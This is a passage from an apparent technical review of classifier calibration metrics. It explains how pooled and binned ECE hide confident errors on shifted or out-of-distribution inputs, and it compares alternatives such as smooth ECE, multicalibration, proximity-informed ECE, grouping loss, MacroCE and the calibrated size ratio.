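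These failures would be almost invisible in a pooled score if unseen subtypes were rare. Suppose they make up 1% of a test set and ResNet-50 performs as it did on ImageNet-25. The pooled ECE is then at most

$$0.99 \times 2.5 + 0.01 \times 21.7 \approx 2.7 \text{ points},$$

a rise of about 0.2. Cancellation plays almost no part, because the network is overconfident on both groups. After temperature scaling, the pooled ECE would be at most 1.6 points. A developer looking only at that number would see a clear improvement, while the ECE on unseen subtypes stood at 17.8.

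### Satellite images and language-model judges

Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier for satellite and aerial images on top of each of 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random features. On clean test images from four datasets, the two pretrained groups had nearly the same mean ECE, 0.034 and 0.038.

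The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not reduce the ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on photographs. Accuracy should fall when heavy cloud hides whatever the label refers to, but a calibrated classifier would lower its confidence to match.

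The ranking of the encoders by ECE also changed. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings on clean images and at the third level of cloud, but 0.72 between the third and fifth levels. ECE measured under moderate cloud is thus a fair guide to ECE under heavy cloud, but ECE measured on clean images is not. Results under cloud also do not carry over to other shifts. Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated encoder at the third level of cloud, with an ECE of 0.09, but it was only average at the same level of motion blur, where its ECE was 0.09 and ViT-L/16's was 0.04.

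Separate scores also show trade-offs. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a model with a built-in estimate of uncertainty. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. In a pooled test set of mostly clean images, the Gaussian process would look worse. With separate scores, someone who expects a lot of cloud can still choose it.

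In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models used as judges, which read an answer and output a probability that it is correct. They fitted recalibration methods on one task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarisation or code. They ran 1,176 of these transfers across 13 judges and eight tasks, and counted a transfer as harmful if it worsened the Brier score on the new task.

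In the main set of 448 transfers, temperature scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 13% of cases and Platt scaling in 34%. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%, but with only 40 answers per task, the difference between 13% and 9% is too small to be statistically meaningful. The old task's temperature usually helped because the judges were so badly calibrated to begin with, with a mean ECE of 0.39. Four stronger judges started with better probabilities, and Platt scaling from another task did harm in 55% of their transfers.

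A temperature fitted on data from another setting was useless under cloud but often helpful for the judges. A developer can find out whether such a temperature will help in a new setting only by testing it on labelled data from that setting.

### Better estimators

Other researchers have tried to repair the formula instead of changing the data it is applied to. The simplest repair, which Nixon and colleagues recommend, is to put the same number of predictions in each bin. This made little difference for Su and colleagues. On ImageNet-25, 80% of seen-subtype predictions fell into the top bin of 15, yet switching to equal-size bins changed none of their seen–unseen gaps by more than 0.7 points. Binning matters less when a classifier is overconfident throughout, because there is little underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence within a bin.

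A second fault is that the exact ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, and an event always follows the first and never the second. A model that assigns 0.5 to both has an ECE of 0. If it assigns 0.501 to the first and 0.499 to the second, its ECE is 0.499. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the binned ECE in this case depends heavily on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins has an edge at 0.5 and gives an ECE of about 0.5, while an odd number gives about 0.

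Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, removes the edges. It spreads each prediction's gap $c_i - p_i$ over nearby probabilities with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1, and then adds up the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(c_i - p_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

Widening the curve never increases $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma$, so exactly one width satisfies $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$. That value is the smooth ECE, so the user doesn't have to choose bins or a width. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, it is about 0.02.

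Chidambaram and colleagues instead add random noise to the model's score before converting it to a probability, and call the resulting metric logit-smoothed ECE. They prove that its value never jumps. They also compared it with smooth ECE and ordinary binned ECE for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The three metrics gave nearly identical values with anywhere from 1 to 100 bins, so the jumps in binned ECE may seldom matter in practice. This is good evidence for keeping binned ECE on standard test sets, but the experiments did not include small groups of confident errors.

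Cutoff calibration error is designed for decisions that depend on a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues define it as the largest total gap over any interval $I$ of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Cutoff} = \max_{I}\;\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i:\,p_i \in I}(c_i - p_i)\Bigr|$$

Provably, no data-based method can reliably estimate the exact ECE for every model with continuously varying outputs, but the cutoff error can be estimated for any model. The proven margin of error for that estimate is wide, about 0.22 for 10,000 predictions at 95% confidence. Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order could lower the average loss from decisions made with a threshold rule by at most twice the cutoff error.

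The worked example shows how much these repairs achieve. The last column is for the test set that includes the 50 OOD inputs, all of which the model gets wrong at confidence 0.99.

| Measure | Ordinary inputs only | With 50 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| ECE, ten equal-size bins | 0.0030 | 0.0070 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.0030 | 0.0053 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |

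All three repairs increase the measured error when the failures are added, so they fix the cancellation in this case, but none removes the dilution. Each gap $c_i - p_i$ lies between −1 and 1, and every formula divides it by $n$, so a group that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set can raise the smooth, logit-smoothed or cutoff error by at most $\varepsilon$, which is 0.005 here. The same limit applies to equal-size bins, apart from the effect of moving their edges. Rossellini and colleagues point out that an interval's error can be small merely because few predictions fall in it. The measured error is 0.99 only when the 50 inputs are scored separately.

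### Someone has to name the shift

The main objection to separate scoring is that a developer can score shifted data separately only after someone has thought of the shift and collected labelled examples of it. Su and colleagues could test unseen subtypes because their datasets already had fine-grained labels, some of which they held back.

Afrin and Shihab prove with a small example that unlabelled data are not enough to calibrate a judge in a new setting. In their example, every input in the new setting looks the same, and the judge's answers are right either 25% or 75% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must return the same probability in both, and that probability will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

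Importance weighting avoids the need for new labels by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. It works if the old data cover the new inputs and the model is equally likely to be correct on a given input in both settings. In the transfers between real tasks, Platt scaling had a mean Brier score of 0.362 with or without it. The texts of the two tasks typically had so little in common that a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly, which left almost nothing to reweight. Su and colleagues expect the same difficulty with unseen subtypes.

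Inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as the house numbers used by Hein and colleagues, do not need to be labeled one by one. Every prediction on them is wrong, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. However, evaluators still have to think of testing that kind of input.

A shifted split that is scored separately can still hide failures, because averaging within the split dilutes them just as pooling all the data does. In the ImageNet-25 results, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 21.7 points on unseen subtypes as a whole, but 2.2 on unseen dogs and 80.6 on unseen big cats. It classified 5.3% of the unseen big cats correctly, compared with 96.0% of the seen ones. Each broad class makes up a twenty-fifth of the split, so the big cats add at most 3.2 points to its ECE.

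In training, the network had seen 117 subtypes of dog but only three of big cat. It was generally more overconfident on unseen subtypes when it had seen fewer subtypes of that class (a rank correlation of −0.82). Su and colleagues tested this directly by training on one to four subtypes per class with the same number of images. As the number of subtypes increased, the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points. They caution that the number of subtypes seen does not reliably identify which individual class will fail.

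A split's ECE also does not give the number of confident errors. An ECE of 0.2 could mean that every prediction is slightly too confident, or that a fifth of them are wrong but made with near-certainty. Lehmann and colleagues counted some of the confident errors. For about 10% of test images, averaged over encoders, datasets and corruptions, the corruption shifted the features by more than the median amount and the model gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. A user who relies on high-confidence answers needs to know the number of confident errors as well as the ECE.

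Known shifts are still worth scoring separately. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration metric, even though cloud, sensor noise and blur are familiar problems in that field. For shifts nobody has identified, a developer can define many groups in advance from input features and require calibration in each.

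## The view that calibration must hold within regions of the input space

A classifier that reads scans from two machines can be right 95% of the time on one and 85% on the other, while giving all of them a confidence of 0.9. If each machine supplies half of the scans, the classifier is calibrated on average. On the view in this section that isn't enough, because a confidence of 0.9 should mean 90% accuracy for each kind of input. For every region $R$ in some chosen collection, the condition is

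$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\ X \in R) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

If the only region is the whole input space, calibration within regions is the same as ordinary calibration. If every input is its own region, the model's confidence must equal its true chance of being right on that input, which nobody can check when most inputs occur only once. Practical proposals fall between these extremes and differ mainly in how they choose the regions.

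Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) list the regions in advance in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a bank could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt the members who are likely to repay.

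Their stronger condition, multicalibration, starts from a collection of groups, each with at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. Group membership must be computable from the data about a person, for instance from a combination of four attributes, and the groups may overlap. Let $x_i$ be the prediction for person $i$ and $p_i^*$ the true probability. The predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ and every predicted value $v$,

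$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[p_i^* \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

apart from a small fraction of each group with rare predicted values. An algorithm can reach this condition by repeatedly finding a group and a predicted value that violate it and shifting those predictions. The number of labelled examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a developer can include thousands of them. There is also little cost in accuracy: some multicalibrated predictor always has a mean squared error less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in any comparison set.

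The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the labelled examples and does not extend to inputs from another distribution. The method is also better suited to tables of customer data than to images, because no simple combination of pixel values defines "drawings of dogs".

### Proximity bias

For images, a developer can define regions by how isolated an input is. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this with the features in a network's penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. For each image $x$, they found the ten images in a held-out set with the closest features, $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$, and defined the proximity of $x$ as

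$$D(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{dist}(x, x_j)\Bigr).$$

An image with the same features as its neighbours has a proximity of 1. Proximity falls to 0.61 when the mean distance to the neighbours is 0.5, and to 0.05 when it is 3.

A network has proximity bias if its accuracy at a given confidence depends on proximity. Networks also tend to give isolated images lower confidence, so Xiong and colleagues compared isolated and crowded images matched by confidence. They sorted the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest groups. They drew 10,000 images from the high group and paired each with the low-group image closest to it in confidence, then did the same in the other direction. They discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. The bias index is the network's accuracy on the matched high-proximity images minus its accuracy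 on the matched low-proximity images. An index of 0.05 means that, at about the same confidence, the network is right 5 percentage points less often on the isolated images.

They applied this procedure to 504 ImageNet networks from timm, a public library of image models. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level for over 80% of them, and remained significant for 72% after a correction for running so many tests. Temperature scaling barely changed the index. More accurate networks tended to have a larger index, and among the more accurate networks, transformers had a larger index than convolutional networks.

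Xiong and colleagues suggest overfitting as a cause. Accuracy was 31.7 points lower on validation images than on training images at low proximity, and 0.6 points lower at high proximity.

The 80% figure shows that the bias is common but not how large it is. With up to 20,000 images in each group and accuracy near 80%, a difference of about 0.8 points would be statistically significant. The networks date from 2023 or earlier. The images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the isolated images were mostly unusual examples of known classes.

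### Proximity-informed ECE

To measure what ordinary ECE misses, Xiong and colleagues condition on proximity as well as confidence:

$$\mathrm{PIECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},D}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}, D) - \hat{P}\,\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

PIECE stands for proximity-informed expected calibration error. In an example from the paper that introduced it, half of the inputs have proximity 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The classifier has confidence 0.7 on every input, but it gets 50% of the low-proximity half right and 90% of the high-proximity half. Overall accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0. Within each half, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2, so the PIECE is 0.2.

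To compute it from a test set, they sort the predictions into 15 confidence bins of equal size and split each bin into ten cells of equal size by proximity. With the same confidence bins for both measures, the result can never be lower than the ECE. Let $G_{m,h}$ be the sum of the gaps $c_i - p_i$ over cell $h$ of bin $m$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Bigl|\sum_h G_{m,h}\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \sum_h |G_{m,h}| = \mathrm{PIECE}.$$

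The two are equal only if no bin contains both overconfident and underconfident cells. The proof holds for any split of the bins, even a random one, and chance differences between small cells will raise the result. A higher value alone is therefore not evidence that proximity matters.

A test on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 drawings of ImageNet classes, provides better evidence. Xiong and colleagues fitted recalibration methods for a large Vision Transformer on ImageNet photographs and measured both errors on the drawings. The methods included multi-isotonic regression, a version of isotonic regression for many classes, and their own ProCal, which adjusts confidence according to proximity. The version of ProCal used here shifts each confidence by half the gap measured on held-out photographs with similar confidence and proximity.

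| Recalibration | ECE | Proximity-informed ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Multi-isotonic regression | 0.003 | 0.042 |
| Multi-isotonic regression, then ProCal | 0.012 | 0.027 |

After multi-isotonic regression, the network looks almost perfectly calibrated on the drawings, with an ECE of 0.003, but its proximity-informed ECE is 0.042. Chance can't explain that value, because each of the 150 cells holds about 333 drawings, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 0.022 at most on average. A developer who scored the drawings separately from the photographs, as the previous view recommends, would have seen only the ECE of 0.003, and would have rejected ProCal because it quadruples the ECE, even though it reduces the error within proximity groups.

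After temperature scaling, however, the two measures nearly agree, because the network's errors at a given confidence then mostly go in the same direction and few of them cancel out.

Proximity measures how close an input is to others, so inputs in different regions can have the same proximity. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally sparse regions, both with a predicted probability of 0.6. The event occurs 55% of the time in one region and 65% in the other. Inputs from both regions fall into the same cell, so their calibration gaps cancel in the proximity-informed ECE, just as in the ordinary ECE.

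### Regions chosen to expose differences in accuracy

The grouping loss of Perez-Lebel and colleagues does not depend on any particular choice of regions. Let $Q$ be the true chance that the classifier is right on a given input, and $C$ its accuracy over all inputs with the same confidence. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{P}-c)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat{P}-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

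In the cancer example, half the people with a predicted risk of 0.6 have a true risk of 1 and the other half have a true risk of 0.2. Their average true risk is 0.6, so the calibration loss is 0. Each true risk is 0.4 from that average, so the grouping loss is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The irreducible loss is 0.08.

Nobody knows $Q$ for a single input, but the average of $Q$ over a region is the accuracy there. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore fit a decision tree to the penultimate-layer features on half of the labelled data. The tree splits each confidence bin into regions whose accuracies differ as much as possible. They then measure the spread of the regions' accuracies on the other half and subtract the spread expected from chance and from varying confidence within a bin. The result is only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because accuracy may also vary inside a region.

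Researchers tested 15 pretrained vision models on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Most of the models had substantial grouping loss on these images and on corrupted photographs, but there was little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. A language model that judged the topics of Yahoo Answers questions had grouping loss on five topics missing from its training data, but there was no evidence of any on the five it had trained on. These results support the view most strongly for out-of-distribution inputs, since the correct labels were known classes or topics but the inputs were unlike the training data.

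After isotonic regression, one ConvNeXt network was calibrated on ImageNet-R overall, but it was still strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in the other. Isotonic regression can't correct both parts because it makes the same adjustment to all predictions with the same confidence.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar provide evidence on more recent models, though only on language models with at most 14 billion parameters. To search for regions with worse calibration, they use a second network that places inputs with overconfident answers near each other, and does the same for inputs with underconfident answers. They then average the gaps in each neighbourhood.

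A search like this can find spurious patterns, so the researchers repeated it for six of their 48 model-benchmark pairs with shuffled training and validation labels, 20 times each. On human preference data, the calibration error of Ministral-3-14B's worse region exceeded its overall error by 0.117 with the real labels and by 0.000 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.135 and 0.063, so the search could account for nearly half of that excess. In all six pairs, the excess was larger with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

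### Local calibration

Local calibration goes further and draws a region around every input. Barbera and colleagues estimate the class frequencies near input $x_i$ by a weighted average of the labels of other inputs, with larger weights $w_{ij}$ for closer ones:

$$\hat{\theta}(x_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, y_j, \qquad \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $y_j$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The classifier is locally calibrated if, for every input, its list of predicted probabilities differs from $\hat{\theta}(x_i)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. This definition covers every class's probability, whereas an earlier one by Luo and colleagues (2022) covers only the top class's.

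The local calibration error compares probabilities with outcomes in the neighbourhood of each input and averages the gaps. The maximum local calibration error is the largest gap.

To reduce these errors, Barbera and colleagues add a small network on top of a trained one. It learns new features and new class scores together, so that the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies among neighbours. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the local calibration error to 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the next best method. Their method also had the lowest local calibration error on CIFAR-100 and on a set of medical images. Its ordinary ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.0048, slightly worse than the best competitor's 0.0037. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether the gains hold on OOD inputs.

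### Small groups within regions

Conditioning on regions removes cancellation between them, but dilution depends on how a measure combines the regions' gaps.

| Approach | How it chooses regions | How it combines gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | Groups listed in advance | Limit on every group |
| Proximity-informed ECE | Distance to the ten nearest neighbours | Average weighted by size |
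| Grouping loss | Decision tree on the network's features | Average of squares, weighted by size |
| Local calibration | Neighbourhood of each input | Limit on every neighbourhood |
| Local calibration error | Neighbourhood of each input | Average over inputs |

In the version of the worked example where the 50 OOD inputs receive a confidence of 0.98, like 6,000 of the ordinary ones, the ECE is 0.0019. If regions separate the two groups perfectly, the surplus of 30 and the deficit of 49 add up instead of cancelling, giving 79/10,000, or 0.0079. That is an improvement, but the ordinary inputs alone score 0.0030. The failures add only 0.0049 because the average still weights regions by size. The grouping loss is about 0.0048 if the 6,000 ordinary inputs are all equally likely to be right.

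Realistic cells would not separate the groups perfectly. With 15 confidence bins and ten proximity cells in each, a cell holds about 67 inputs. Even if the OOD inputs are the most isolated of all, spreading them evenly over the bins at 0.98 confidence puts only five or six in each lowest-proximity cell. The proximity-informed ECE is then about 0.0073, and the gap in the worst cells is about 0.08, compared with 0.98 on the OOD inputs alone.

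Limiting the calibration gap in every group prevents errors from being averaged out across groups, but they can still be averaged out within a group. Suppose that multicalibration covers groups with at least 5% of the population and allows a gap of 0.1. A group of 500 could contain all 50 OOD inputs and 450 ordinary ones, all at confidence 0.98. If the classifier gets every OOD input wrong and 98% of the ordinary ones right, its accuracy in the group is 0.882. The gap is 0.098, so the classifier passes despite its confident errors on the OOD inputs, which make up a tenth of the group.

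Smaller regions would expose the failures but also make the largest gap between confidence and accuracy unreliable. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can show a large gap in a neighbourhood with only one input. This may be why the maximum local calibration error stayed near 0.7 on CIFAR-100 for the best methods that Barbera and colleagues tested.

### OOD inputs with ordinary features

Apart from multicalibration, these methods usually group similar inputs by the network's own features. The last layer computes the class scores from the penultimate features alone, so two images with the same features get the same confidence. If an OOD image has nearly the same features as ordinary photographs of cats, the network will label it a cat with high confidence. Its proximity will also be high, so these methods can miss the error.

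Some confident errors are not hidden in this way. In the theorem of Hein and colleagues, confidence nears certainty on scaled-up inputs only because their features grow without limit, and measuring proximity would show that these inputs are extremely isolated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also used decision trees to find real differences in accuracy from features alone. Judging by the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was or what kind of rendition it showed.

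Other evidence is less favourable. In the unseen-subtype experiments, a feature-based distance was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the new subtypes when the network was trained from scratch. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a region with worse calibration than the overall figure in 58% of model-benchmark pairs when they grouped inputs by the language models' original features, compared with 80% when they used their learned arrangement of inputs. The original features mostly showed overconfidence that varied little between inputs. The benchmarks weren't designed to test OOD inputs, so this result is only indirect evidence about such inputs.

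In the worked example, if the OOD inputs are spread evenly over all levels of proximity, every cell contains the same mixture as the whole bin. Conditioning on proximity then has no effect, and the proximity-informed ECE stays at 0.0019, apart from noise.

Proximity also depends on which images supply the neighbours. If they include the 50 OOD inputs and those inputs resemble one another, the ten nearest neighbours of each will be other OOD inputs, and none will look isolated. Proximity can flag them only if the neighbours come from ordinary data. Local calibration has a related weakness because its weights always add up to 1, so the estimate for an isolated input comes from the nearest labelled examples, however far away they are. If those are all cats, a confident answer of "cat" counts as locally calibrated.

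A decision tree or a second network can learn the regions from errors instead, but this requires labelled examples of the failures. Nobody has to name the shift in advance, so this view depends less on foresight than separate scoring does, but the test set must still contain the shift. Smaller regions also require more labels. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove for their algorithm, the number of labelled examples is proportional to $1/\gamma^{3/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum group size as a fraction of the population, so reducing $\gamma$ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the number of examples by about 32.

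## The view that confident errors must weigh more

Scoring by region exposes confident errors only if they cluster in a region that someone can describe or that the network's features can identify. A metric can also keep an average from hiding these errors by giving them more weight wherever they occur, so that a wrong answer at confidence 0.99 counts more than one at 0.60.

The argument starts from how the ECE measures miscalibration, as the difference between confidence and accuracy. In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) compare a prediction of 0.49 for an event that happens 50% of the time with a prediction of 0.0001 for an event that happens 1% of the time. The gaps are nearly equal, at 0.01 and 0.0099, but the second prediction is too low by a factor of 100. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) apply the same reasoning to confidence. If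 accuracy is 0.05 below a confidence of 0.55, the classifier makes about a tenth more errors than its confidence implies. At a confidence of 0.95, the same gap means it makes twice as many errors as implied. They conclude that a gap at confidence $p$ should be judged relative to $1-p$, the implied error rate.

### Measures that keep the bins

The maximum calibration error ignores the sizes of the bins and reports the largest gap. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more:

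$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

For the same bins, the RMS error always lies between the ECE and the maximum error.

Both measures work well if the confident errors have a bin to themselves. In the worked example, 100 equal-width bins separate the 50 OOD inputs at 0.99 from the ordinary predictions at 0.98. The maximum error is then 0.99 and the RMS error 0.070, compared with an ECE of 0.0080. But with the usual ten bins, the 50 errors share the top bin with 5,910 correct predictions. Adding the errors shrinks the gap in that bin from 0.0050 to 0.0032, so both measures improve.

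Narrower bins create a different problem because a bin with few predictions can show a large gap by chance. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) omits maximum error from its comparison of training methods because sparse bins and rare events can distort it, though the paper acknowledges that the worst deviation often matters more than the average in high-stakes uses.

Sumler and colleagues showed how bad the distortion can be. They trained two small networks, one to predict people's income bracket and one to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. They scored each network's probabilities raw, after Platt scaling and after isotonic regression. They also used resampling to estimate how high each score could go by chance if the model were calibrated. The maximum error was between 0.93 and 0.97 in all six cases, and five of the six passed as calibrated on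 that measure. One of the five was the raw income model, although its ECE was eight times the limit. Isotonic regression cut that model's ECE from 0.070 to 0.008, but its maximum error rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.949.

The overconfidence error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each gap by the bin's mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{OE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr)$$

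Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) introduced overconfidence error in *On Mixup Training* because confident wrong predictions can be especially harmful in high-risk applications. The extra weight is small, since a gap at 0.99 confidence counts only 1.65 times as much as the same gap at 0.60. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also still cancel within a bin. In the worked example, the top bin starts out underconfident, so the overconfidence error stays at 0 until the 31st OOD error.

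A developer can also lower the overconfidence error by making a classifier underconfident. Thulasidasan and colleagues studied mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. With stronger blending, the networks became underconfident, which raised the ECE, but the overconfidence error kept falling.

### Measures that score each prediction

The confident error rate needs no bins. It is the share of all predictions that are wrong and have a confidence of at least $\tau$:

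$$\mathrm{CER}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : c_i = 0,\ p_i \ge \tau\}$$

Correct predictions can lower this rate but never cancel an error. The rate suits a user who acts on every answer at or above a threshold, for whom an error at 0.99 does as much harm as one at 0.999999. But it doesn't compare the number of errors with the number the confidences imply. In the worked example, the 90 ordinary errors at 0.98 are fewer than the implied 120, but all of them count at a threshold of 0.98. A classifier whose confidence never reaches the threshold has a rate of 0, however poor it is.

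Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, were concerned that rare wrong answers hardly affect an average over all predictions when accuracy is high. Their macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) averages right and wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i:\,c_i=0}p_i\Bigr]$$

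Si and colleagues tested a question-answering system on HotpotQA, whose questions came from a different source than the system's training data but still had correct answers. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.444 to 0.137 but MacroCE only from 0.462 to 0.456. It had mostly moved the confidences towards the overall accuracy, which doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. They then compared the system's final answer with the answers from copies saved earlier in training, and set the confidence to 1 if enough of them agreed and to 0 otherwise. MacroCE fell to 0.390, while the ECE was 0.413. On questions like those in the training data, people shown these confidences were slightly better at judging whether answers were correct than people shown temperature-scaled ones (F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.54).

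MacroCE measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can penalise accurate probabilities. A classifier that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is calibrated, yet its MacroCE is 0.5. To minimise expected MacroCE, a classifier should report 1 for every answer whose chance of being right exceeds its overall accuracy, and 0 for all others. If overall accuracy is 0.90, an answer with a 95% chance of being right would get a confidence of 1, and one in twenty such answers would be a fully confident error. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidences.

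The Brier score and the log score don't reward exaggeration. Both are lowest on average when each confidence equals the true chance of being right. Applied to confidence and correctness, they are

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-c_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[c_i\ln p_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The Brier penalty for one prediction cannot exceed 1, so a few terrible errors can have little effect on the average score when there are many confident right answers. The log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for an error at confidence 1. However, the usual multiclass log score uses the probability of the correct class, which doesn't exist for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

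Both scores also depend on how hard the task is. In the worked example, about 80% of the log score on ordinary inputs comes from the 3,950 predictions at 0.80, which are exactly calibrated. The entropic calibration difference (ECD) of Sumler and colleagues removes this part by subtracting the log score that one would expect if the confidences were correct. The result simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ECD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-c_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

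The ECD averages 0 for a calibrated classifier and is positive if overconfidence dominates. A right answer can lower the sum by at most about 0.28, while a wrong one can raise it without limit. Sumler and colleagues found that a classifier of Portuguese hate speech had an ECE of 0.077, which many readers would accept, but an ECD of 0.48 because it gave wrong answers with near certainty. The ECD is also 0 if every confidence is 0.5, whatever the accuracy, so Sumler and colleagues call such a classifier safe even though it may be useless.

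The CWSA family of scores, as Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe it, rewards correct predictions in proportion to their confidence and penalises overconfident mistakes.

### The calibrated size ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a much steeper penalty. Their calibrated size ratio (CSR) adds up $1/(1-p_i)$ over the wrong predictions and divides by the number of all predictions:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,c_i=0}\frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

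A calibrated classifier gets one in 100 predictions wrong at confidence 0.99, and that error counts 100. Of 100 predictions at 0.80, it gets 20 wrong, and each counts 5, which again makes 100. The total at each level of confidence equals the number of predictions there, so the average is 1. With $q(p)$ for the share of predictions at confidence $p$, the derivation is

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \sum_p q(p)\,\frac{1-p}{1-p} = \sum_p q(p) = 1.$$

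The name comes from how one can interpret values above 1. If the CSR is 10, one would expect a calibrated classifier to make errors like these only in a dataset ten times as large. The CSR is also the average payout per prediction of an insurer that charges 1 for each prediction and pays $1/(1-p)$ whenever the prediction is wrong. The insurer breaks even if the classifier is calibrated.

The penalties for a single wrong answer differ most near certainty:

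| Confidence | Brier | Log score | ECD | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

In a finite test set, the CSR of a calibrated classifier varies around 1 by chance. A prediction at confidence $p$ contributes $1/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing, so its variance is $p/(1-p)$. This gives a standard deviation of

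$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}},$$

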